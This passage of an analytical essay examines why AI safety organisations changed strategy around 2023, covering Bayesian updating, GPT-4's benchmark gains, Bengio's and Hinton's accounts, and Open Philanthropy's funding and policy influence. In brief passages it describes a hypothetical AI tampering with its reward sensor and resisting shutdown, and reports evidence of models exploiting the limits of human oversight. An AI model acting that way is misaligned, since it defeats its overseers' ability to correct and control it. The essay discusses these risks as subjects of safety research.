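People who expected a result should barely change their views when it arrives. Imagine another group that also starts at 20% but has followed the field closely and is 90% sure the result is coming. It thinks the result is 98% likely if human-level AI is near and 88% likely if it isn't. When the result arrives, the group's probability that human-level AI is near rises only to 22%. A failure would have changed it far more, to 4%. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, these two probabilities average exactly 20%, and for any consistent set of beliefs the average equals the starting probability. Someone who expects, on average, to be more worried next year should therefore be more worried now.

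This limits how far any result can move a person. The new probability can be no higher than the old one divided by the probability the person had assigned to the result. A group at 20% can therefore reach 40% only after a result it had thought at most 50% likely. A group at 33% could reach 40% after a result it had thought 83% likely, so people close to their threshold can change strategy after a result they largely expected.

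Joe Carlsmith, who worked for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety, applied this reasoning to fear of AI in May 2023. He had noticed that many people became much more worried about a catastrophe each time a better model came out. That made sense if the model surprised them, but many would have said beforehand that AI was going to improve. Suppose someone is 80% sure that a future model will be "scary smart", and would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. Carlsmith worried that, while the model was still far off, people would guess that they would put the risk at only 20% even if it turned out to be scary smart. They would then give an overall estimate of 18% and jump to 50% when the model arrived, even though it was what they had predicted.

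He had made this mistake himself. In an earlier report he put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that sufficiently advanced systems would exist by then at 65%. Together those numbers implied that he would put the risk at only about 8% if he were faced with such systems. He realised that he would be much more frightened than that.

A Bayesian can still expect to become more worried, within limits. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace, the critic of the fire alarm argument. A passenger on a boat heading down a river thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill. If there is no waterfall, the passenger will see a sign to that effect halfway there. The passenger's estimated risk of death is 8% now and will probably rise to 10% when no sign appears. But if it rises to 50%, the reasoning has gone wrong, because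 the passenger already expected to see no sign.

Safety groups had predicted rapid progress for years, so GPT-4 should have surprised them less than almost anyone. This is a serious difficulty for the view that strategy follows technical evidence. One reply is that these groups expected such a system eventually but not by March 2023, so its timing was new evidence. Another is that groups already near the threshold for changing strategy needed only a little more evidence. Both replies hold only if GPT-4 was at least somewhat better than these groups expected.

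### What GPT-4 added

A single impressive ability may come from a narrow method, as Deep Blue's chess ability did. Large gains on many unrelated tests are harder to explain this way. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on several dozen examinations and standard benchmarks, including the bar examination that drew so much attention. A selection of the results shows how broad the gains were and where there were none.

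| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| US law school admission test | About 40th percentile | About 88th percentile |
| US Biology Olympiad semifinal | 31st to 33rd percentile | 99th to 100th percentile |
| Advanced Placement calculus, marked from 1 to 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 70.0% | 86.4% |
| Short programming tasks in Python | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| Graduate admission test, writing | About 54th percentile | About 54th percentile |
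| Advanced Placement English literature, marked from 1 to 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Competitive programming rating | Below 5th percentile | Below 5th percentile |

OpenAI did not train GPT-4 specifically for the examinations. On translated versions of the 57-subject test, the model scored higher in 24 of 26 other languages than any earlier model had in English. Most of these results would have been very surprising to someone who thought language models only repeated familiar English phrases.

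Examination scores can overstate ability, because a model may have seen the questions during training. OpenAI found that this had happened with a minority of the problems, so it ran each examination again without them and reported the lower of the two scores. Critics still suspected that some tests had leaked into the training data. *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (2023) reports an independent test on a university examination, in which GPT-4 scored 24 points out of 40, level with the average student and 3.5 points above GPT-3.5. The graders knew which scripts were GPT-4's, but the result suggests a real improvement that was smaller than the most quoted percentiles implied. A comparison based on ordinary use also suggests a real but limited improvement. When OpenAI asked people to compare replies without knowing which model wrote them, they preferred GPT-4's to GPT-3.5's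 on 70.2% of 5,214 prompts.

All these comparisons leave out GPT-3. A researcher who had tried every model since 2020 saw the improvement gradually, while someone who had last looked at GPT-3 saw it all at once when GPT-4 came out in March 2023. GPT-4 was much stronger evidence for the second person, even though both read the same report.

GPT-4 also provided evidence about whether AI would keep improving as developers made models larger. After GPT-3, a sceptic could reasonably expect the gains from scale to run out. Researchers had found that a model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts text, tends to fall along a smooth curve as computing power grows. OpenAI described this curve with the formula *L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c*, where *C* is the computing power used in training and *c* is a floor that the loss cannot fall below. Because *b* is negative, each tenfold increase in computing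 power shrinks the gap between the loss and the floor by the same fraction. OpenAI fitted the curve to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power and, shortly after GPT-4's training began, used it to predict the final loss accurately. It used a similar method, with models trained on up to a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, to predict how often GPT-4 would solve most groups of programming problems.

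The continuing trend was evidence against a plateau. So was GPT-4's result on a test called Hindsight Neglect, where larger models had previously done worse than smaller ones but GPT-4 did much better. However, the accuracy of the forecasts also weakens the evidence view when it is applied to people who knew of them. Staff who had predicted GPT-4's loss learned almost nothing when the prediction came true. The result was news to people outside the company who had doubted that the curve would hold.

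GPT-4's exam results were informative even to people who trusted the scaling curve, because a low loss doesn't reliably predict a high test score. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the problem in multiple-choice tests to the probability that a model gives to the wrong options. A model can become more confident in the right answer and still answer incorrectly if its confidence in one wrong answer rises even more. Someone could therefore have been sure that GPT-4 would predict text better but still unsure whether it would pass the bar exam.

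### What changed Bengio's and Hinton's minds

Two of the most prominent people to warn about AI risk in 2023 have described in detail what persuaded them. Yoshua Bengio gave his fullest account in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, from August 2023. He had read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book about the danger of losing control of AI and understood the argument, but did not change the direction of his work. Human-level AI still seemed decades or centuries away to him, and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel threatening.

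When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was increasingly impressed, because it had largely mastered language, which he had not expected. GPT-4 then made clear progress on deliberate reasoning, probably through more computing power and more or better data alone, although his papers had argued that such systems lacked some of the ingredients for it. He had also spent over two years on a method that might close the remaining gap. These developments changed his estimate of when human-level AI would arrive to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

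Bengio told the US Senate much the same in July 2023. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he said that the scientific method behind the new systems was not revolutionary, but that he was surprised by how much capability came from applying it at scale. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he attributes his decision to sign the pause letter to an "unexpected acceleration" and adds that he would probably not have signed a year earlier.

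Geoffrey Hinton began to change his mind because of PaLM, a Google language model that the public could not use as they later used ChatGPT. He told the Spectator, in Lazarus's *The godfather of AI* (2023), that PaLM had shocked him by explaining why a joke was funny. For 49 of his 50 years in the field, he had believed that brains were better than the programs he built to imitate them. Now he thought that digital intelligence might be better.

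His reasons were partly theoretical. Copies of a digital model can each study different data and then share what they have learned, while a person who understands quantum mechanics has to teach it slowly to someone else, as Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. Hinton also thought that GPT-4 knew perhaps a thousand times as much as a person, though it had about a hundredth as many connections as a brain, which suggested to him that its learning method was better. In a test described in Coconote's *Hinton's Insights on AI's Future*, a transcript of the same talk, he told GPT-4 that his house had white, blue and yellow rooms, that yellow paint faded to white within a year, and that he wanted every room white in two years. GPT-4 advised him to paint the blue rooms yellow, which took common-sense reasoning he had not thought it could manage.

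In a 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton distinguished his own change of mind from the public's. "It changed for the general population when ChatGPT came out," he said, but it changed for him when he understood the advantages of digital systems. He recognised these while working at Google on language models that would run on low-energy analogue hardware, which cannot share knowledge as digital systems can. Later in the interview he described a "eureka month or two" that combined this insight, PaLM's joke and the release of ChatGPT. He added that very similar Google systems, which he had seen a year before ChatGPT, had affected him strongly.

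Both men also drew conclusions from how people reacted to ChatGPT, mostly about companies. Bengio wrote that commercial competition had increased tenfold since its release, that companies might become less open, and that the less cautious ones now had an advantage. Hinton told Lazarus that Google had held back its chatbots while it led the field and had no choice but to release them once OpenAI and Microsoft had released theirs. The race made Bengio think that regulation was urgent. Hinton believed that competition with China ruled out any halt, and he called it silly to sign petitions for one. The two held similar beliefs about the technology but disagreed about the pause letter, so their change of belief did not by itself determine what they would do.

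These accounts are good evidence that technical results mattered, but they can't show that attention did not. Scientists have a reason to prefer a story in which data changed their minds, and Hinton stressed different parts of his story in different interviews. There are also two possible explanations for the delay between his seeing Google's chatbots and his alarm in early 2023. PaLM and the earlier chatbots may have moved him part of the way, as the first result does in the worked example, and GPT-4 may then have taken him past his threshold. Or he may have needed the rest of the world to start talking about the subject. Neither man ran a safety group in 2022, so their accounts explain how the campaigns gained two famous supporters, but not why established groups changed their plans.

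Bengio's later views give the evidence account some further support. By January 2026 he had become more hopeful, which Fortune (2026) attributes to a line of technical thinking rather than a single breakthrough. Public awareness of AI had grown a good deal since 2023, so his worry eased while attention was rising.

### Whether ChatGPT was new evidence

On this view, ChatGPT gave newcomers new evidence even though it was barely more capable than the models developers could already use, because evidence depends on what a person has already seen. A newcomer learns more from trying a model than from reading about it. The examples that laboratories publish are usually the best of several attempts, as GPT-2's unicorn story probably was, so a reader can't tell how often the model fails. A user picks the questions, including ones designed to expose the model's faults, and sees every answer. Bengio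 tested ChatGPT this way and found fewer faults than he expected, which would have been just as informative if nobody else had heard of it.

Carlsmith's experience shows that the reply has limits. He knew about the scaling trends and expected language models to improve fast, so the new ones did not surprise him intellectually. But when he first used one, he felt a jolt that he described with the words "real deal" and "fire alarm". He regarded this as an error to correct, because his feelings were catching up with facts he already had. People like him did change in response to ChatGPT and its successors, but it is misleading to say that new technical evidence changed them, because they already had the evidence and had not yet taken it seriously.

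The reply also fails for anyone who already knew GPT-3.5 well, as staff at several safety groups could have. They could still learn from ChatGPT's launch that the public wanted such a product and that rival companies would rush to compete, which might reasonably make them expect faster progress. Public attention would then have influenced strategy by changing their beliefs about technology. A defender of the evidence view can accept this, but would have to give up the claim that attention was only a side effect.

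### When beliefs and strategy should move

If technical evidence causes changes in strategy, people's beliefs should change when they learn of a result, whether or not anyone else is paying attention. Researchers who read the GPT-3 paper in May 2020 should have changed their estimates then, two months before searches for the model peaked. The outsiders who tested GPT-4 before ChatGPT's launch should have become more worried in autumn 2022, while public attention was still low. Experienced users of GPT-3.5 should have changed their views little in December 2022 and more in March 2023, when GPT-4 was released. The size of each change should also depend on surprise, so people who had forecast a result should change their views less than people who had doubted it. A poor result should move beliefs the other way, even in a year when AI is constantly in the news.

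If this view is right, strategy should change after beliefs do, with some delay for hiring and budgeting. Forecasts and surveys can show when beliefs changed, and dated strategy statements, such as MIRI's, can show whether a new plan came after a new belief. Research groups founded soon after GPT-3 would support the view, because there was hardly any public attention at the time to cause them. The strongest evidence against it would be an organisation that turned to advocacy in 2023 even though its estimates of when human-level AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be had not changed since 2021. A defender could not explain this by saying that the organisation's beliefs had crossed a hidden threshold, because those beliefs would not have changed.

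## The view that evidence and attention do different jobs

An organisation that turned to policy work in 2023 without changing its mind about AI would be hard to explain on the evidence view. Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025) came close to being one. It had funded work on AI risk since 2015. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, its chief executive, Alexander Berger (2024), wrote that the level of public interest in systems like ChatGPT had surprised the organisation but the underlying developments had not. He still planned to spend considerably more on AI and other catastrophic risks.

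Berger's reasoning suggests a third explanation of the change in strategy. A safety group learns from capability evidence how urgent the problem is, and that evidence also determines which technical research the group can do. Public attention determines how much the group can win in politics. On this view, a group can sensibly respond to both.

### Berger's three criteria

Open Philanthropy chose causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability. A problem is important if solving it would do a lot of good, and neglected if it receives little money or attention from others. Berger called the increased salience of AI "a more complicated consideration" than the other changes of the period, and went through the criteria one by one.

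He thought catastrophic risks from AI were no longer neglected in terms of attention, since the mainstream news now discussed them regularly. But he still saw little philanthropic funding from anyone else, so Open Philanthropy was as eager as before to be involved.

As evidence of tractability, Berger pointed to many pieces of legislation, high-level international meetings and new government AI safety institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan. He also thought the Overton window had widened significantly. These are signs that officials were interested, but they don't show that the resulting laws were useful. Some of them also resulted in part from Open Philanthropy's own spending, since Berger credited its grantees with contributing to the British summit on AI safety and the American executive order on AI.

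Berger came to expect AI to transform the world more than he had previously thought, and he thought it more important to avoid bad outcomes. The new systems surprised some of his colleagues less because they had already assumed that such breakthroughs were likely.

That difference qualifies Berger's remark that the developments had not caught the organisation off guard. He had worked mostly on global health, American policy and animal welfare, and became sole chief executive in 2023, after his co-founder Holden Karnofsky left to work on AI safety full-time. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), he recalled doubting early on that the AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues believed. He had also begun each of the previous few years half expecting progress to slow. An organisation can therefore respond late to evidence that its specialists absorbed years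 earlier, if its leader was less convinced than they were.

Berger also had reasons to spend more that were unrelated to ChatGPT. The FTX Future Fund, a large funder of work on catastrophic risks, collapsed in late 2022 when its founder's cryptocurrency exchange failed. Open Philanthropy had expected the fund to eventually give away tens of billions of dollars. Where it lacked clear data, Open Philanthropy assumed that 1% less money in a field makes an extra grant about 1% more cost-effective, because the best opportunities get funded first. By that rule, losing more than half of the expected future funding more than doubled the value of an extra dollar. Berger gave no such estimate for the rise in attention. His review shows how one large funder reasoned about public attention, but not how much of the new spending was due to it.

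### When publicity looked like a hazard

The same funder had applied the same criteria in 2016, the year of AlphaGo's victory, and wanted less publicity. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance that AI would bring change on the scale of the industrial revolution within 20 years. He rated the problem extremely important and highly neglected. His biggest reservation had long been tractability, because work on a technology that might be a century away "could easily be futile".

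Karnofsky thought that raising the profile of AI risk could encourage inaccurate press stories, which could lead to premature regulation. Researchers who opposed such regulation might then refuse to discuss the risks at all. He believed that the AI systems of the time posed few risks and did significant good, so regulating them would probably be unhelpful or harmful. He was interested in supporting institutions that could say publicly whether and when governments should intervene, even if they ended up arguing against regulation for the foreseeable future.

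By 2024 the organisation saw officials' interest as an opportunity. The amount of attention had changed, but so had the technology that officials would be regulating. Attention makes policy work worthwhile only for people who think a government could do something useful, and that judgement depends partly on what AI systems can do. AlphaGo's huge audience, for example, was of little use to a funder who thought regulation would be premature. The roles of evidence and attention are therefore not entirely separate.

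### Research that needs capable models

The capability of existing AI systems also limits what technical researchers can study. Karnofsky gave the example of a program that learns by trying to increase a numerical reward. Trained on a video game, it learns to score points. A far more capable version with access to the outside world might instead tamper with the sensor that reports the reward, and then avoid being shut down. He noted that this behaviour might not appear until a system was quite sophisticated, so an earlier version could pass every test. In 2016 researchers could study this problem in theory, but they had no system sophisticated enough to show it on that scale.

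In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, argued that some serious problems might arise only in systems close to human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. These methods include Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and debate, in which models argue opposing sides and a person judges. A small model may criticise or argue too poorly for researchers to learn whether the method works.

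Anthropic published this explanation of its strategy in March 2023. For years it had preferred to publish research without explaining its strategy, but more people had become aware of AI progress and the company felt an explanation was "timely". Public attention affected when Anthropic explained its strategy, while the technology determined which experiments it could run.

Anthropic builds and sells large models, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that safety research requires them. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI*, a LessWrong post, describes critics who regard the argument as an excuse to build ever more capable systems for profit and status. Even if stronger models make new experiments possible, it does not follow that a safety group should build them, since researchers can study models that others have already made. Some of the work on Karnofsky's list, such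 as mathematical methods for verifying that a system meets its specification, could begin before large language models existed.

### Two shocks to an imaginary funder

A worked example can show how evidence and attention affect different kinds of work. Karnofsky developed the three criteria around 2013, according to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, a reference page on a site for people interested in effective giving. A later version, which Owen Cotton-Barratt developed for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, defines them as quantities that a funder can multiply:

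good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The terms on the right are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order.

Suppose a funder is choosing between policy work and technical research on the same problem. All the numbers are invented. Solving 1% of the problem does 10 units of good. The world spends $20 million a year on the policy work and $50 million on the research, so an extra $1 million increases policy resources by 5% and research resources by 2%. Each 1% increase in resources solves 0.1% of the problem through policy work and 0.4% through research. An extra $1 million therefore does 5 units of good in policy and 8 in research, and the funder chooses research.

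For the attention shock, suppose a chatbot becomes famous. The funder has already used the underlying model for a year and learns nothing new about AI, so importance stays at 10. But officials begin to return calls, and the tractability of policy work triples. Some new donors also raise policy spending to $25 million.

The capability shock starts again from the original position. A laboratory shows the funder a much stronger model that the public never hears about. The funder now thinks that solving 1% of the problem would do 15 units of good. Researchers can use the model to run experiments that were impossible before, so the tractability of research rises by half.

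| Situation | Kind of work | Importance | Tractability | Neglectedness | Good per extra $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Policy | 10 | 0.1 | 5 | 5 |
| Before | Research | 10 | 0.4 | 2 | 8 |
| Attention shock | Policy | 10 | 0.3 | 4 | 12 |
| Attention shock | Research | 10 | 0.4 | 2 | 8 |
| Capability shock | Policy | 15 | 0.1 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Capability shock | Research | 15 | 0.6 | 2 | 18 |
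| Both shocks | Policy | 15 | 0.3 | 4 | 18 |
| Both shocks | Research | 15 | 0.6 | 2 | 18 |

After the attention shock, the next dollar should go to policy. After the capability shock, policy and research are both more valuable, but research's lead over policy has grown.

In this example, greater importance alone cannot change the ranking, because it multiplies both results by the same amount. It gives the funder a reason to spend more in total, perhaps by taking money from another cause, but no reason to move money from research to policy. The earlier example of a safety group revising its probabilities had a different result because it assumed that policy work was useful only if human-level AI was near. If that assumption is right, alarming evidence alone can make policy the better choice. But if greater urgency raises the value of research and policy equally, something else has to explain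 a move towards policy, and attention is an obvious candidate.

The last two rows resemble spring 2023. For people who knew GPT-3.5, ChatGPT was close to a pure attention shock, but GPT-4 soon produced an attention shock and an evidence shock at once. A funder who expanded both research and policy work that year would have acted sensibly, but nobody could have told from its budget which shock mattered more.

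### Why following attention can be rational

The funder who moves to policy after the attention shock is acting rationally despite having learned nothing about AI, because the same money now does more good there. Yudkowsky suspected that anyone who would find it easy to act if everyone else agreed was not really held back by uncertainty. But acting might also feel easier then because it would be more likely to succeed. His test can't distinguish someone who is afraid of looking foolish from someone who has correctly judged that nobody in government is listening.

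Research in political science suggests that public attention changes what campaigners can win. Culpepper (2012), in *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, summarised his main finding as "business power goes down as political salience goes up". Companies have disproportionate influence over rules that few voters care about. A small charity arguing for limits on AI companies should therefore have better odds once the public is interested. However, *Quiet politics in tumultuous times*, an article on the following decade's research, concludes that lobbying on low-salience issues "seems alive and well", so companies may continue to shape the technical standards under a bill even when the bill itself attracts voters' interest.

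Attention can also reduce the value of policy work by attracting other funders. In the example, policy work remains more valuable than research only while total policy spending stays below $37.5 million. At $60 million, the added funding would cancel the whole gain from friendlier officials. Open Philanthropy faced a similar question in March 2015, when it could not predict whether the Ebola outbreak in West Africa would bring much new money into preventing pandemics. Berger still reasons this way. He told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the organisation does not spend more on American democracy partly because the cause is "not as neglected". If ChatGPT had brought many new donors into AI policy, he might have used the same criteria to decide to fund something else.

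If companies and their allies organise in response to the publicity, as they did in 2024, policy work becomes less tractable and each dollar spent on it achieves less. With policy spending at $25 million, a fall in tractability from 0.3 to 0.2 would make policy and research equally good. A group that follows attention has to keep checking whether officials are still listening and who else is talking to them.

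This argument supports a change in spending, but not a belief that catastrophe is more likely because more people are discussing it. It also doesn't excuse a lack of preparation, since a funder who expected the public to notice AI eventually had reason to hire policy specialists beforehand, as finding and training them takes time. Berger admitted that Open Philanthropy did not have enough staff to take all the opportunities that arose as AI drew more attention.

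### What would count against the view

An explanation with two causes and three criteria can fit almost any history. Defenders of this view can credit attention if advocacy grows, credit capability if research grows, and say the shock was too small if neither does. The view is testable only if they specify in advance which kind of work each shock should affect. A surge of public advocacy after an advance that hardly anyone noticed would then count against it, as would a surge of technical research after publicity alone.

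GPT-3 could have provided the first kind of counterexample, but safety groups' advocacy changed only modestly after its release, as the view predicts. The view also predicts that technical research grew at about that time, and there is some rough evidence that it did. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* finds that the number of people in technical safety work began to rise quickly around 2020, while growth in non-technical work, which includes policy and advocacy, sped up around 2023. Between estimates made in 2022 and 2025, the technical field grew from about 300 to 600 full-time staff, and the non-technical field from about 100 to 500.

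The timing in these figures is less reliable than it looks. The figures come from team web pages, LinkedIn profiles and guesswork, and the model behind the graphs uses each organisation's current staff count for every year since its founding. The curves therefore mostly show when organisations started, not when they hired. A straight line also fits the non-technical figures for 2010 to 2025 well, so the acceleration in 2023 may be slight.

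The events of late 2014 and 2015 are a better candidate for the second kind of counterexample. In late 2014 and early 2015, AI risk was in the news because of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and warnings from Hawking and Musk. Open Philanthropy had paused its investigation of AI risk to await a Future of Life Institute conference, and it called the outcome a "major update". After the conference, the institute released its 2015 open letter, and Musk then committed $10 million to research. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015), the institute chose 37 AI safety research teams to receive a total of $7 million from Musk and Open Philanthropy. A book, a letter and a famous donor had preceded a large increase in technical funding, and neither Open Philanthropy nor the institute attributed the increase to a new AI system.

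A defender can reply that the letter was also expert evidence. Open Philanthropy had wanted to know what mainstream computer scientists thought of Bostrom's arguments, and it concluded from the letter that many of them saw useful research to do. That information about the tractability of research would have been just as valuable if no newspaper had reported the letter. This is a fair account of Open Philanthropy's decision, but it doesn't explain why Musk was interested enough to offer the money. He had publicised Bostrom's book months earlier. The episode suggests that attention can bring donors and scientists into technical work as well as help people gain access to government, so the view is too narrow if it confines the effects of attention to politics.

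Events after 2023 fit this view better. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) reported less appetite for AI safety policy in 2024 than in 2023. Yet he found technical safety research "increasingly fruitful", because models had become capable enough to test long-standing predictions. For instance, there was now suggestive evidence of models exploiting the limits of human oversight, the kind of danger that Karnofsky could only describe in 2016. According to Coefficient Giving, by early 2025 better models had made such experiments "more tractable", and the main obstacles had become shortages of money and people rather than a lack of useful research ideas. The organisation more than tripled its technical safety grants that year, after what Berger acknowledged was a slow start.

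A capability shock should produce growth of this kind, and the growth came after the political mood had cooled. But Berger is describing his own reasoning, and an organisation that chooses grants by tractability will naturally explain them that way. Groups that never used the three criteria would be a more independent test.

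## The view that money and prepared groups did the work

The preparation view holds that the response of 2023 depended on staff, proposals and money that donors had put in place over the previous decade. When officials became curious about AI early that year, they needed people who could explain it and people who could draft rules. More capable or better-known models would not have supplied those people. Without the donors' preparation, officials might have lost interest or turned to some other complaint about technology.

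In the friendly version of this view, patient donors made sure informed people were available when governments wanted them. In the critical version, the same donors, along with the AI companies, steered governments' attention towards the risk of human extinction and away from harms AI was already causing. People who hold the two versions agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether the influence served the public.

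### Ready before the debate opened

Berger gave a favorable version of this view in his review of 2023. Open Philanthropy had supported researchers and policy experts on AI risk since 2015, so many of them were "well-prepared" when the policy debate began. He thought that without this support, fewer people with AI experience could have helped, and policymakers "would have been slower to act".

Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, and Berger ran the organisation that was claiming credit. But his claim is plausible because placing people in government takes time. In January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT, Open Philanthropy funded a fellowship for 15 people to work on AI or biosecurity policy. According to Open Philanthropy's published list of hosts, five went to government hosts, including Senator Martin Heinrich's office, a Senate Commerce subcommittee and the Defense Department.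 The rest went to think tanks and other non-profits.

The programme then became a separate organisation, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that fellows train part-time for about ten weeks, look for a host willing to take them, and then work there full-time for a year or two. A donor who first thought of such a programme when ChatGPT appeared would also have had to recruit applicants, and would have struggled to place anyone by the summer of 2023, when the pause letter and the extinction statement had already come out.

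### Politico's investigations

In October 2023 Politico investigated the placements, and *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised its findings. Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer led the Senate's work on AI, and each of his three chief allies on the subject had a fellow working on AI or a related issue. Senator Richard Blumenthal also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI.

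Politico also described the fellows as tied to an influence network pushing Washington to focus on long-term risks. Critics feared this would divert Congress from more immediate rules that would restrict technology companies.

The placements and the funding are well documented. The claim that the fellows changed what their senators wanted is an inference, and so is the further claim that this change protected the companies from regulation. Senators who already cared about AI were the most likely to want a fellow, so the leading offices would have had fellows even if the fellows had no effect. Comparing the senators' bills and speeches before and after the fellows arrived would give better evidence. Blumenthal had also just proposed licensing for AI, which is an odd result for a campaign to protect companies from regulation, unless the companies wanted licences.

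Lazzaro called the influence covert, but Open Philanthropy lists the 2022 fellows and their hosts on its website. She also reported that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, about 24 times the cost of that year's fellowship. That lobbying covered all of the companies' issues, though, and a fellow working in a senator's office may have more influence than a visiting lobbyist.

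Zwetsloot replied that Open Philanthropy had been "really hands-off" and that Horizon took no policy positions. Fellows and their hosts chose what to work on, and the subjects included technology infrastructure in Africa and checking AI tools for fairness. Horizon refused money from donors who seemed to want particular policy outcomes. He added that some of the sharper critics of AI companies had worked for them.

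This answers the charge that donors gave orders, but not the subtler charge that a donor can influence policy just by deciding which kinds of expert an office can have for free. Most of Horizon's fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology, the two fields in which Open Philanthropy feared catastrophe. An office that gets free advice on those subjects will probably spend more time on them, even if every fellow is neutral.

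In December 2023 Politico reported on the part that RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, had played in President Biden's executive order on AI. Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, repeated the findings in a letter to RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). According to Cruz, Politico reported that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for the section on the safety of powerful models. A RAND spokesperson said the organisation had given initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations a RAND official had made to the Senate in September 2023.

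RAND plainly helped, since Matheny had said so himself. The six matching recommendations are weaker evidence, because the White House could have got the same ideas from other advisers. Cruz's letter is partisan, and it wrongly describes Open Philanthropy as the charitable arm of OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The worry about conflicts of interest has a better basis, because Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Matheny sat on the trust that oversees the company while running RAND, which had a large Open Philanthropy grant.

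Berger welcomed hard questions about Open Philanthropy's influence and said he wanted other funders to join the field. He also pointed out that its grantees disagreed with one another. One group had found that language models could help people with little training develop new pathogens, while RAND had reported that current models did not increase the risk. RAND's finding is some evidence against the idea that donors were paying for alarming results.

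Whether this influence steered governments wrongly depends partly on whether the warnings are sound. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that so much official concern about extinction needs an equally strong argument to support it, and disputes one of the two main arguments, that advanced AI systems would tend to seek power. If the paper is right, the merits of the case would not account for its success, and money and networks would have to account for more of it.

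### What the companies wanted

Company executives had easier access to governments than any fellow did. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were among those who met Vice President Harris at the White House, and later that month they and the head of Google DeepMind met Prime Minister Rishi Sunak in London. A Common Dreams article criticized American politicians for spending the year hosting "chummy hearings" and private dinners for AI executives, and journalists for treating these as signs of dedication.

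The same three executives signed the extinction statement at the end of May. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, attribute much of the statement's news coverage to signatures from the heads of the leading AI companies. A small non-profit wrote the sentence, but the warning was far more newsworthy coming from people whose companies were building the technology.

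Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also asked the Senate for regulation. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress wants to regulate AI. Big Tech is eager to help* (2023) reports that he suggested companies meet safety requirements, perhaps under a government licensing or registration system. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, advised lawmakers to ask of any such proposal from companies, "What will it mean for their profits?"

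A licensing requirement can help a large company's profits because much of the cost of complying is the same for its smaller competitors. Suppose that complying costs $13 million a year. By October 2023 OpenAI's revenue was running at about $1.3 billion a year, so it would have spent about 1% of its revenue on complying. A start-up with sales of $5 million could not have afforded to comply, which would have left OpenAI with one fewer competitor. A law that applied only to the most powerful models would spare the start-up unless it tried to build one. Critics therefore had reason to look closely at where a proposed rule set its threshold.

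Some critics instead argue that talk of extinction lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they promote self-regulation, which distracts from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) replies that executives are prominent but not alone in the debate, and that companies in competitive markets commonly behave this way whether or not anyone is discussing extinction. Altman did not ask the Senate for self-regulation. According to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), 21 people testified at the six AI hearings that Blumenthal's subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. One of them was Bengio, a university professor.

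A company might publicly ask for regulation while privately resisting it. The Center for AI Policy's *AI’s Lobbying Surge and Public Safety* accuses the big technology companies of trying to block every mandatory safeguard. The Center lobbied for safety rules, so it is not a neutral source, but its complaint suggests that safety groups and large companies were not working as one bloc. OpenAI's position also changed. Axios' *AI+ Government* contrasts the company's later efforts to avoid broad regulation with Altman's support for it a few years earlier. If OpenAI wanted licensing mainly to shut out competitors, it gave up that plan fairly easily. It may have judged in 2023 that some regulation was coming and that it would do better by helping to write it.

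### An elite field beside mass movements

The field was well suited to influencing officials but not to mobilising voters. Campos and Schiff describe it as an "elite-led project" on a subject that had little public salience until generative AI became popular. They trace this partly to its founders, who defined the danger as a technical flaw that computer scientists could help fix. Climate and animal welfare campaigners presented their causes as social problems from early on, so ordinary supporters could help by recycling, eating less meat or joining a protest.

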